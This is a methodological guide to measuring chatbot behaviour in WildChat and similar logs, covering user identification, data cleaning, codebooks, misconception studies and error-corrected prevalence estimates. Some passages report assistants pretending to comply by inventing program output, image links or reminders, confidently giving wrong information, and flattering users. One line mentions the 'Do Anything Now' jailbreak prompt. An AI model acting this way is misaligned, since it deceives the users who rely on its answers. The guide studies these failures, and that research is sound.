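A hashed IP address can represent many people. Households and offices often share one, and some internet providers put large numbers of customers behind a single address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) identifies such addresses from their traffic but cannot determine exactly how many people use each one. If ten students share an address and a chatbot encourages one of them to skip medication, counting by address gives one affected user out of one instead of one out of ten.

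One person can also have many addresses. *WildChat* reports that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, so its matching rules were relaxed to keep those conversations together. Someone who chats at home, in a café and at a library may look like three people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* tries to correct for this by merging addresses in the same state or region that sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. This method can also merge strangers who pasted the same template.

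The request headers in WildChat record the user's browser and preferred languages, which change less often than IP addresses do. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) therefore define a user as a combination of IP address, browser and language settings. This can separate two flatmates with different browsers, but it counts one person's phone and laptop as two users.

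Automated traffic makes the address count even less reliable. WildChat's first release has about five conversations per address, while WildChat-4.8M has fewer than two. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of addresses per day spiked at the same time as templated prompts, while the share of conversations from returning addresses dropped. Many of the apparent new users were probably software that kept changing addresses.

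These errors are most damaging to studies of behaviour that develops over months. If an assistant becomes more familiar with someone whose IP address keeps changing, the later conversations will look like first meetings with new users. Hicke and Tomlinson think such errors may partly explain why they found so little difference between light and heavy users in WildChat.

### A cleaning procedure

The steps below combine filters from several studies. Flagging conversations is safer than deleting them, because researchers can then recalculate a result with each filter switched off.

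1. Look for templates first, because removing duplicates would hide how often a prompt recurs. Hicke and Tomlinson's 500-character rule is cautious, and they warn that it probably misses other automated use. The seven-word rule is much harsher. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) takes a gentler approach, grouping prompts by their first 100 characters and keeping up to five from each group. Any of these rules can remove real people who copied a popular prompt. For example, *WildChat* counts 2,337 uses of "Do Anything Now", a prompt for getting around a model's safety rules, by 531 users. Reading a sample from each large group helps. When Pham and colleagues did this with prompts that shared an opening or ending but came from several users, they found that most were from bots.

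2. Remove exact duplicates, including conversations that appear in both WildChat releases. This can delete separate people who typed the same short message and got the same reply, so it is worth comparing times and addresses before treating two greetings as one.

3. Examine the heaviest addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded those with more than 161 conversations or with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed only 0.2% of addresses but 21% of conversations. It could also exclude a translator, a frequent traveller or an enthusiast. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2% of the people who asked for fiction were responsible for over 80% of the fiction conversations, and the most prolific started nearly the same story thousands of times. Keeping one conversation per user instead reduces fiction from 34% of the English data to 7.1%. The first figure describes conversations, while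 the second is closer to a share of users. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so researchers cannot apply this step there.

4. Check the language labels by running detection again on the user's own words and reading some examples. In the Australian data, 3.1% of conversations carry the label Yoruba, a West African language, which could reflect real speakers, a template or a labelling error. Keeping only English discards roughly half of WildChat's first release. It can also lose people who switch between languages or paste in a foreign letter for translation.

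5. Cut off dates last, once the earlier steps have shown which months still look abnormal. Hicke and Tomlinson stopped at September 2024 because the number of users remained suspiciously high afterwards even without templates. The cost is that this excludes every conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in WildChat. Pham and colleagues made the opposite choice. They kept only three recent models, filtered the conversations more heavily, and ended up with 172,509 conversations from 25,357 estimated users.

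A finding that holds under all of these choices is much more credible than one that depends on a single filter. Removing templates made no significant difference to the WildChat trends that Hicke and Tomlinson report. *A paradox of AI fluency* mostly excludes Midjourney and Blockman but also reports results with them included, because a real service would receive such traffic too. Since a bot cannot feel flattered or misled, a study of how AI behaves with people should normally present the filtered result first.

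### What an unrepresentative dataset can still show

A few clear cases from different people are enough to show that a behaviour exists, so WildChat does not need to be representative for this purpose. Templates complicate even this use, because 200,000 Blockman conversations are closer to one example than to 200,000 separate examples.

Some findings also carry over to other products. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* examined WildChat users who were active over at least 15 days and had at least ten conversations. Most settled on a few ways of phrasing their requests within about five conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found similarly stable habits in Copilot, where account logins and cookies identify people more reliably. They measured tasks and message length instead of phrasing, so their result supports only the general finding that users form stable habits. Anthropic had reported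 that skilled Claude users tend to work through a problem with the AI instead of handing it over, and *A paradox of AI fluency* found the same in WildChat.

These results come from comparing different users, or one user's earlier and later conversations, so they are probably less sensitive to the overall mix of people. A rate such as "the assistant flatters users in 12% of conversations" depends directly on that mix. Adjusting for the kinds of task people bring only partly corrects for this, and checking whether the rate holds in a company's production traffic requires a separate test.

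The surplus of heavy users is useful for checking some interview studies. All of Volpato's participants turned to AI for emotional support at least once a week, so Copilot users who occasionally look up a fact would be a poor comparison. WildChat's regular users are closer to them in how often they use AI, although the most common subjects in WildChat are creative writing and programming. A search for the persuasive style that Volpato and colleagues describe should include people who returned many times with personal problems, and a strict limit on conversations per address could exclude them.

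## Turning a qualitative finding into something a transcript can show

An interviewer can ask people whether they trusted a chatbot's answer, and why, but someone reading WildChat has only the messages. Many qualitative findings concern beliefs, feelings or intentions. To look for one in a dataset, a researcher has to choose a sign that other readers could also find in the text, then defend the claim that this sign goes with what the person thought, felt or intended. If an interviewee says the assistant felt like a friend, the sign could be calling it a friend, confiding a secret or saying thank you. Each would give a different count, and many people thank a chatbot out of politeness.

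*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science that divides measurement into steps. Researchers start with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "flattery". They narrow this to an explicit definition that connects the concept to things they can observe. Then they build instruments, such as a codebook and a rule for adding up the labels, and use them to take measurements. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often skip the definition, which leaves labellers to rely on their own understanding of the word.

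A written definition also lets people who know the subject challenge it. In one example, researchers count demeaning text by looking for patterns such as comparing a group to animals. Members of the groups concerned might reply that these patterns leave out calling disabled people "inspirational". Someone turning an interview study's finding into a definition could likewise show it to the original participants.

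### Programmers who expect too much of a chatbot

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, which Gabrielle O'Brien and colleagues published in 2025 and expanded in 2026, applies all of these steps to a belief. They define a misconception as a user's mistaken belief that a tool can do something it cannot, or a failure to notice a property that matters for the user's purpose. Nobody can see a misconception in a log, so they look for requests that presuppose a missing capability, such as "summarise the page at this link" sent to a chatbot that cannot open links.

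WildChat suits this question because researchers know that its chatbot lacked web access, tools and memory, so it could not have opened a link when a user asked it to. The same request in a ChatGPT log might have been reasonable, depending on the date and the user's subscription.

The candidate misconceptions came from published studies, the researchers' own teaching, and a symposium in Copenhagen in November 2024, where about 45 software-engineering researchers described confusions they had seen. In one published study, programmers said ChatGPT ran Google searches before answering, although their logs showed that web search was off. In a story from the symposium, a chatbot told someone that a task would take several weeks, and the person came back after that time to ask how it was going. Because some of this evidence is anecdotal, the list is a weaker starting point than a systematic interview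 study, and O'Brien and colleagues treat it as a set of leads to follow up.

They then drew 500 random WildChat conversations labelled as English and containing Python code. Two researchers read 250 each and set aside 85 that were mostly in another language and seven that were unrelated to Python. They flagged possible misconceptions in 78 of the rest, checked each other's choices, and kept 50 after a third researcher settled the remaining disagreements.

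Next, three colleagues who had not chosen these conversations labelled 29 of them. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was only 0.52. Some prompts were hard to parse, some were pasted homework, and some transcripts were very long. Everyone thought the definitions were reasonable, but the original readers had flagged anything that could plausibly be a misconception, while the new labellers flagged only clear cases.

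In the first version of the study, the two original readers reached a kappa of 0.80 on the 50 conversations after revising the codes together, using a lenient measure that counted any shared label as agreement. The three newcomers agreed with the finished labels at only 0.45 to 0.51. A high kappa between two people who wrote the codebook and discussed the cases is therefore poor evidence that anyone else could apply it.

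### Which codes survived

The first codebook had eleven codes. O'Brien and colleagues dropped three because the wording of a request was not enough to identify the belief behind it. One of them, "dynamic analysis", had been the second most common in the first round, with 14 labels. It covered users who seemed to think the chatbot could test a program by running it. A typical prompt was "Fix any bugs in this code and return the full fixed code". A user who means this literally is asking for a result nobody can guarantee without running the program, but someone who wants ordinary help might write the same thing.

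For the other eight, they wrote rules for borderline cases. The table gives the sign, the main exclusion and the number of labels in the first round, when some definitions were looser.

| Code | What the user does | What does not count | First-round labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Asks the assistant to use a web page or linked file | The link appears only in pasted code or an error message | 20 |
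| Algebra | Asks for the value of an expression | Asking for a formula, or accepting code that does the calculation | 7 |
| Code execution | Asks the assistant to run a program or give its output | Asking it to trace the code by hand, or accepting code instead | 4 |
| Session memory | Refers to an earlier conversation as if the assistant remembers it | Pasting in the relevant part of that conversation | 4 |
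| Non-text output | Asks for an image or plot | Asking for code that draws it, or accepting such code | 3 |
| Local machine access | Asks the assistant to use the user's own computer | Asking for instructions to carry out oneself | 3 |
| Continuous training | Asks for the "latest" version of something | Naming a particular version | 1 |
| Clear session | Tells the assistant to clear the chat | Telling it to ignore what came before | 1 |

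Algebra is the least obvious of these. The models could often give the right answer, but they generated it like any other text, without a calculator. A user who trusts the answer as they would a calculator's misunderstands the tool, even when the answer is correct.

Kappa was 0.62 in the second round of labelling and then rose to 0.72. The clearer rules presumably helped, but so did removing the codes that were hardest to see. The improvement doesn't mean O'Brien and colleagues could detect the beliefs they dropped.

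### From 11,429 conversations to 450

Reading every English Python conversation by hand would have taken too long, so O'Brien and colleagues used three language models to narrow them down.

| Stage | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Filters found English conversations with Python code | 11,429 conversations |
| Broad screening | gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, checked each one for each code | 2,080 possible labels in 1,712 conversations |
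| Second screening | Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked those labels again | 1,039 possible labels in 957 conversations |
| Labelling and review | Claude Opus 4.7 applied the codebook, then people reviewed 953 conversations | 754 conversations after review and cleaning |
| Result | Reviewers confirmed or added at least one label | 450 conversations |

The screening model had instructions to accept any reasonable reading under which a code might fit, because a later stage could remove a false alarm but could not recover a missed case. For labelling, Opus instead had instructions to apply the definitions accurately and the exclusions strictly. In a validation test, Opus agreed with the human labellers about as well as they agreed with one another.

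The reviewers could see each of Opus's labels and its reasons before accepting or rejecting them. This makes checking faster, but people may accept a plausible explanation they would not have thought of themselves. Their agreement with Opus in this stage is therefore weaker evidence than independent labelling would have been. Nobody inspected the 1,041 possible labels that Sonnet rejected. If one in ten of those was correct, the study missed about 100 labels.

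For these reasons, O'Brien and colleagues present their counts as lower bounds, not as prevalence. The 450 conversations make up 3.9% of the 11,429. In the first round, 50 of the 408 usable conversations (12%) had a label. The two figures describe nearly the same data. The later figure is probably lower because the later codebook had fewer codes and a stricter threshold, and because the screening missed cases. Anyone who quotes a rate of misconceptions in WildChat without the definition could be off by a factor of three.

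The final corpus of 450 conversations has 478 labels because 25 conversations have more than one. Continuous training and clear session were still rare, with six and five labels respectively. The conversations came from 338 hashed IP addresses, 45 of which contributed 157 conversations.

### What the assistant did when it could not comply

The codes so far describe users, but a study of AI behaviour needs separate codes for the replies, because a request that rests on a false belief and a reply that encourages the belief are different findings. *Codebook reference*, a guide for people labelling misconceptions in WildChat, makes this distinction: "WildChat doesn't have misconceptions, users do." For example, an assistant's claim to have visited a link is not alone evidence that the user expected it to.

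O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of reply, several of which can occur in one conversation. Sometimes the assistant refused. Sometimes it answered with a warning, for example that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. Sometimes it did a different task, such as writing a script to draw a plot when the user had asked for the plot itself. Sometimes it pretended to comply, by linking to a picture it had supposedly made, inventing a program's output or confirming that it had set a reminder. And for many algebra requests, it gave an answer without saying how it had reached it.

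They counted only refusals, by searching the assistant's messages for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to". At least one appeared in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The search misses refusals phrased differently, and a match could concern another request in the same conversation. The remaining 69% are not all cases of the assistant pretending, because they include warnings, substitute answers and correct sums.

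The refusal rate varied greatly by code, at 62.9% for conversations with a request for non-text output and 25.3% for those involving internet access. This is probably partly because a text-only chatbot can easily make up what a web page says but cannot easily fake a plot. The codebook also explains part of the difference. If a user asked for a plot and accepted a script instead, the conversation was not labelled, so refusals are overrepresented among the labelled conversations. O'Brien and colleagues applied the same rule to algebra and code execution, but not to internet access.

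O'Brien and colleagues also found that 18% of the IP addresses with a request for internet access had another in a different conversation, while none had a repeat request for non-text output. Perhaps people learn from a visible failure but keep believing a chatbot that convincingly pretends to do what they asked. But people who got a refusal may also have given up on the chatbot and disappeared from the data, and they cannot tell these explanations apart.

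### Beliefs that leave no trace

Some of the best-supported misconceptions on the original list do not appear among the eight codes. In earlier research, beginners were alarmed when the same prompt produced a different program the second time, because they expected a chatbot to behave like ordinary software. A user with this belief might resend a prompt, get a different answer and choose between the two without commenting. The log would show only a repeated prompt, which could equally come from someone who knows that answers vary and wants another option.

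Much the same applies to beliefs about how much text a model can use well. One WildChat user pasted in a prompt of roughly 6,000 words, including what looked like earlier conversations. The user may have believed that more information always helps, or may have known the model's limits and chosen to include that much text deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest interviews and experiments for such cases. An interviewer could ask how the user expects the assistant to find a bug, and an experimenter could ask people to predict what a change in the prompt will do.

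Even a clear sign of a misconception can mislead when the user is testing the system. Some people asked the chatbot for trivial arithmetic, perhaps to find out what it would do. Others asked whether it could run code or make pictures. Someone who asks a chatbot to draw a cat may believe that it can, hope that it can, or want to record it failing. The study therefore refers to "potential" misconceptions.

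Anthropic ran into the same limit in *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which tried to measure how skilfully people use AI. Only 11 of its 24 desirable behaviours can be observed directly in a conversation. The other 13 include being honest about AI's role in one's work, and Anthropic thinks they may be among the most consequential. The absence of a message is good evidence that a user didn't do something only if doing it would normally lead to a message. In 9,830 Claude conversations, users checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often when Claude produced a document, program or similar output than when it did not. They might have trusted polished work too readily, or they might have run the program or shown the draft to a colleague.

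### Defending the link between the sign and the belief

Wallach and colleagues describe several tests of whether a measure captures its concept. One is content validity, which means that the definition covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. The eight codes are a fairly good measure of misplaced expectations about a chatbot's features but a poor measure of everything programmers misunderstand about language models, so a fair summary of the result would name the features.

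A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with another measure of the same thing. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and MIT researchers, reports that users' survey answers correlate with the automatic labels on their conversations. This supports using the labels to compare groups of users, but a correlation across thousands of people does not show that the label is right about any one of them.

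WildChat's users are anonymous and can't be surveyed, but a researcher can often test a sign on the qualitative study's own material first. Volpato and colleagues had 75 transcripts from people they also interviewed. Suppose a researcher thinks that calling the assistant "you" and thanking it is a sign of forgetting that it is a machine. The researcher could label the transcripts without looking at the interviews, then check whether the people with the most labels were those who described forgetting. If they weren't, there would be little point in counting the sign in a million other conversations. With 24 people this is only a rough check, but it could rule out a bad sign with little effort.

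Discriminant validity is the extent to which a code picks out what it is meant to rather than something else. A code for flattery, for example, should not pick out every cheerful reply. A researcher could test this by collecting replies that are warm but critical and checking how often labellers call them flattering.

It also helps to ask what else should happen if the interpretation is correct. A user who expects a picture should object to a script, and some did. One wrote, "directly draw a plot in this chat window", after the assistant supplied Python code. Such objections are much stronger evidence of a mistaken expectation than the first request, because the user had a chance to clarify and repeated the demand. They would be worth counting separately in a larger study.

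### Writing a code that other people can apply

*Team Based Qualitative Analysis-Macqueen*, a reader's notes on a paper by Macqueen and three colleagues, lists six parts of a codebook entry: the code's name, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples. A code for a conversation dataset also needs a unit of analysis and a statement of what would count against the finding.

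A label can apply to a message, an exchange or a whole conversation, and OpenAI and MIT's classifiers use all three. One labels a whole conversation for loneliness, while a narrower one checks whether a single assistant message contains a pet name such as "sweetie". The labeller sees earlier messages for context but judges only the last one. The researchers then mark a conversation as positive if any message in it is, and they warn that this creates more false positives in long conversations. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly mark about 2% of two-message conversations but about 40% of 50-message ones. A chatbot might then seem more affectionate in longer conversations purely because of labelling errors.

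Inclusion rules work best when they refer to words or actions rather than motives. For session memory, O'Brien and colleagues require an explicit reference to another conversation, such as "last time" or "yesterday". Mentioning code that isn't in the transcript doesn't count, because the user may have forgotten to paste it.

Exclusions should come from real disagreements. It's hard to predict that someone will mistake a web address inside an error message for a request to visit it, but easy to write a rule once it has happened. Each exclusion changes what the final number means, as the refusal rates show. O'Brien and colleagues generally withhold the label when in doubt, which suits a claim that a behaviour exists much better than a claim that it is rare, because withholding labels lowers the measured rate.

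An anchor case is a conversation that the team agrees is a clear example. It gives new labellers something to compare with and provides a quick test of software. O'Brien and colleagues tried five screening models on 12 anchor conversations with eight codes each, which made 96 yes-or-no decisions per model. Gemma 3 27B found every anchor but returned yes for 82 of the 96, so it would have screened out almost nothing. GPT-4o-mini also found every anchor and returned yes for 55. Both versions of Llama 4 missed at least one anchor. Over ten repeated runs, gpt-oss-120b found every anchor and returned yes for between 17 and 20. Anchors don't test how a labeller handles difficult cases, so a set of near misses is useful too.

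Researchers most easily leave out the statement of what would count against the finding. A search for signs of a misconception will turn up some in any large dataset. O'Brien and colleagues mention that many users pasted in error messages, which may mean those users knew the chatbot could not run the program and see the error itself. Counting signs of correct understanding alongside the mistaken requests would give a more balanced picture of what users believe.

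Volpato found that the AI's language was uniformly personalised, positive and persuasive. The invented entry below tests only whether replies are positive about users' plans.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Praise before assessment |
| Unit | One assistant reply to a message in which the user describes a plan for dealing with a personal problem |
| Count it when | The reply praises the plan, or the user for making it, before mentioning a drawback or alternative |
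| Do not count it when | The reply only expresses sympathy, or the praise is part of a text the user asked for |
| Anchor case | A user plans to leave a job to avoid a colleague, and the reply opens with "That's a brave decision" |
| Near miss | The reply to the same user opens with "That sounds exhausting" and asks about savings |
| Evidence against the finding | Replies to such messages that open with a drawback, a disagreement or a neutral question |

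The word "uniformly" makes this claim easier to test, because a substantial share of replies without praise would contradict it. Researchers should decide how large that share must be before they see the count. They should also include every suitable message in the sample, whether or not the reply contains praise, so that they can compare replies with and without it.

### Whether a language model follows the codebook

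A language model has already learned general meanings for words like "flattery" and "protest". *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that it may label texts by these meanings instead of the researcher's definitions. When the two mostly overlap, the labels will look accurate and the problem will be hard to notice.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on labelling news reports, where the correct label can depend on fine distinctions. Its codebook counts announcing a hunger strike as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one as a concession. The paper scored the models with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The average score was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules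 for borderline cases added.

But reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2% of labels in a test of 312 texts, although the definitions stayed the same. He and colleagues also attached the category names to different definitions, and the models did badly. That test is less informative because some of the old names were left in the instructions, which may have confused the models.

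In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) found that codebooks economists had written for human labellers worked as prompts with little change, and agreement with people reached 82–88% across three tasks. Detailed definitions, context and examples generally helped more than clever formatting, though extra detail sometimes made small models worse. Changes in formatting and wording had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, while the smaller Qwen model was more sensitive to them, so larger models are probably steadier. The agreement figures are somewhat high because Çelebi and Penczynski tested the models only on messages that two people had labelled the same way, which are likely to be the easier ones.

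O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem of order by asking about one code at a time, which took eight requests per conversation in the first screening. Researchers who put the whole codebook into one prompt can run a few hundred conversations twice, reversing the entries the second time, and read the conversations whose labels change. A changed label may mean that a definition needs another exclusion or that the model is too weak for the job.

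## Finding, labelling and counting cases in a large dataset

Finding examples of a behaviour in a million conversations is much easier than estimating how often it occurs, because the estimate depends on how many cases the search missed and how often the labeller was wrong.

### Ways to find cases

The simplest method is to search for particular words or phrases. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* used lists of phrases to find chatbot replies that appeal to research, experts or another outside authority. Such language appeared in 31.9% of the replies it analysed, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Word lists are easy to run and give the same result every time, but they miss phrasings nobody thought to include. A list built around "great idea" would miss "you've clearly thought hard about this". The researchers revised their lists after reading matches in both WildChat and ShareChat, then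 froze them before modelling how users responded, so they could not adjust the lists to get a result they liked.

An embedding search compares texts by meaning. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A researcher can take a passage from an interview study's transcripts and retrieve the closest passages in WildChat. This finds similar passages even when the wording differs, but it can match them by topic more than by behaviour. A flattering reply about a divorce may be closer to a blunt reply about a divorce than to a flattering reply about a business plan.

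Clustering works without an example: software groups similar embeddings, and a person or a language model names the groups. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, clustered ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The clusters revealed uses, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, that OpenAI's standard categories include in broader ones. Clustering is good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but a single heavy user or template can produce a large cluster.

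*WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website for browsing WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its search page has ten filters, including keyword, country, language, model and minimum number of turns. A search takes about half a second, compared with 19 minutes for a simple program that reads through the data. A second page shows conversations as dots on a map, with similar ones close together.

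Deng and colleagues tested the site by looking for cases from earlier studies. One study had described a journalist who asked the chatbot to rewrite other people's articles. A search for a phrase from that request returned one conversation, and clicking its hashed IP address brought up all 15 of the user's conversations that the study had analysed. A search for "Visa Officer" led to a new case, in which someone apparently working for an immigration firm had pasted in clients' private details.

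The WildVis map uses only the user's first message, so it cannot group conversations by how the assistant replied. It displays 1,500 conversations per dataset, and the search page retrieves at most 10,000 matches. Deng and colleagues intend WildVis mainly for exploration, not for final counts.

A researcher can use a language model to apply a full definition to a whole conversation, as O'Brien and colleagues did for programmers' misconceptions. This costs more than the other methods, and its gaps are harder to find. Anyone can notice what a word list leaves out by reading it, but to find the cases a model missed, someone has to read the conversations it rejected.

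### From search results to a rate

Suppose a word search flags 2,000 of 100,000 conversations, and people who read a sample of the flagged conversations find that 80% are real cases. That makes about 1,600 cases, but nobody has read the other 98,000 conversations. If a random sample of 500 of those contains five cases, the unflagged conversations contain about 980 more. The prevalence is then about 2.6% instead of 1.6%, and the search found about 62% of the cases.

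This estimate is rough, since five cases in 500 are compatible with anything from about 320 to 2,270 missed cases. Without the second sample, though, there would be no way to estimate the number at all. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* used a language model to label whether users checked or challenged the chatbot's answers. One person then reviewed 200 of the positive labels of each kind, and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. Nobody reviewed the negative labels in the same way, so the study's data can't be used to estimate how many checks and challenges the model missed.

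When a behaviour is rare, using a simple random sample means reading hundreds of irrelevant conversations to find each case. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Software gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to be sampled. Every item has some chance of selection, and each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

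A WildChat study could do the same by reading one in ten flagged conversations and one in 1,000 unflagged ones. Each case found among the flagged conversations would count as ten, and each found among the unflagged ones as 1,000, so one mistaken label in the unflagged group could change the result a great deal. When Pinterest's measured rate changes unexpectedly, experts recheck the positive labels that affect it most.

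### Labelling 100,000 conversations

Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof's *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* is the clearest example of large-scale labelling. They wanted to know how often a chatbot fails without the user giving any sign of it. They first read through WildChat, guided by rough labels from a language model, and then each reviewed 100 conversations closely. They developed eight categories from this reading, which they call archetypes.

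| Archetype | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI confidently gives wrong information and the user accepts it |
| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to something the user did not ask |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The AI keeps producing much the same output despite corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts itself without acknowledging the change |
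| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution and without complaining |
| Partial recovery | The AI or the user notices a problem, but the AI only partly fixes it |
| Mystery failure | The user does not get what they wanted, and no other archetype explains why |

Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled the random sample of 100,000 English conversations and found a failure in 62,557 of them. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible because the user objected or showed frustration, and 9% were a mixture. The walkaway was the most common archetype, followed by the silent mismatch and the confidence trap.

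Potts and Sudhof developed their labelling method by having two models, Opus and GPT-5.4, compare labels on 1,000 conversations and refine the guidelines under human supervision. When the two models labelled whole conversations directly, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.62 on whether there was a failure and whether it was visible. Potts and Sudhof therefore split the task into two steps. Three models first marked 63 narrower signals, such as a factual error or a user's correction. Opus and GPT-5.4 then assigned the final labels from a short report of those signals, without seeing the conversation. Kappa rose to 0.84, and for the walkaway it rose from 0.16 to 0.81.

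This improvement is less reassuring than it looks, because both models read the same summary in the second stage and so had much less to disagree about. The difficult judgments were now in the first stage, where kappa was 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. Potts and Sudhof do not report comparing the final labels with human labels. They point out that checking one conversation thoroughly can take extensive research, and that Opus is much more capable than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models it was judging. Opus's greater capability is a good reason to trust its labels for factual errors, but a weaker reason when the label depends on what the user wanted.

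The 79% figure also depends on conversation length. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, invisible failures made up 50% of all failures. The walkaway is also ambiguous, because someone who got a usable answer and left can look the same as someone who gave up. The study is good evidence that complaints alone are a poor measure of failure. The overall failure rate of 63% is harder to interpret without knowing how often Opus was wrong.

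### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

A labeller can miss true cases or flag non-cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use these two numbers to correct a rate measured by a language model. The correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978.

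Let $\theta$ be the true prevalence, $Se$ the sensitivity, $Sp$ the specificity and $p$ the share of conversations the labeller flags. The flagged conversations consist of the true cases it caught and the non-cases it wrongly flagged:

$$p = Se \cdot \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives $p = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\theta + (1 - Sp)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected prevalence:

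$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a model flags 3% of conversations for flattery, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected prevalence is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. The table shows these rates applied to 10,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 102 | 12 | 114 |
| No flattery | 198 | 9,688 | 9,886 |
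| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The model labelled 98% of all conversations correctly, but about two-thirds of the conversations it flagged are false alarms because non-cases far outnumber cases. The share of false alarms rises as the behaviour gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items will produce about as many false alarms as real detections.

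When a behaviour is common, a classifier's missed cases and false positives can cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and it flagged 26.1% of skills. Correcting for its errors only changed the figure to 26.5%, because the number of vulnerable skills it missed nearly equalled the number of safe ones it flagged.

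The same formula shows how much the missing validation could matter for *Invisible failures*. If Opus had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the corrected failure rate would be 61%, close to the published figure. At the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.60, it would be 45%. These error rates are invented, but carefully checking a few hundred conversations could provide real ones.

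Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample, which adds uncertainty. In the flattery example, suppose the specificity of 0.98 came from 200 non-cases, four of which the model wrongly flagged. The true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. At the low end, the corrected prevalence is 2.7%. At the high end, false alarms could account for every flagged conversation, and the true prevalence could be zero. With 2,000 non-cases and 40 false alarms, the range for prevalence narrows to roughly 0.3% to 1.8%.

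Lee and colleagues give a general formula for this uncertainty, where $n$ is the number of conversations the model labelled, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of non-cases and true cases in the human-labelled sample:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

Labelling more conversations with the model shrinks only the first term. When behaviour is rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the specificity. Researchers measuring something rare should therefore spend most of their checking time on non-cases. A weak labeller, whose sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, magnifies every error because it makes the denominator close to zero.

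### Where the error rates came from

A model's sensitivity and specificity depend on which conversations it labels, and a sample found by searching is usually unrepresentative. A search for "brilliant" meant to find flattery will also return questions about brilliant colours and brilliant scientists. These are easier to mistake for flattery than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so specificity will probably be lower among the search results than in the whole dataset. Sensitivity will probably be higher, because cases that contain an obvious keyword are the easiest to recognise.

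*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, corrected for classification errors only within the reports its first search had found. The correction worked well because about 78% of those reports were real cases. According to the study, when only about one report in 1,000 is a case, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. Correcting within the search results cannot recover cases the search missed, so estimating overall prevalence still requires a sample of the remaining reports.

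Other studies use error rates measured on different data or skip the check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same point. It measured the model's error rates on pairs that involved AI reviewers and applied them to pairs written entirely by humans, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption". *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* reused classification prompts from earlier research on ChatGPT and did not validate them again on WildChat.

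Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also reused classifiers, from OpenAI and Anthropic, but validated each one against human labels. This is worthwhile because classifier errors can distort the measured share. In a hypothetical example, a classifier catches 80% of the true cases, but only 40% of the conversations it flags are true cases. If it flags 20% of all conversations, the true share is 10%.

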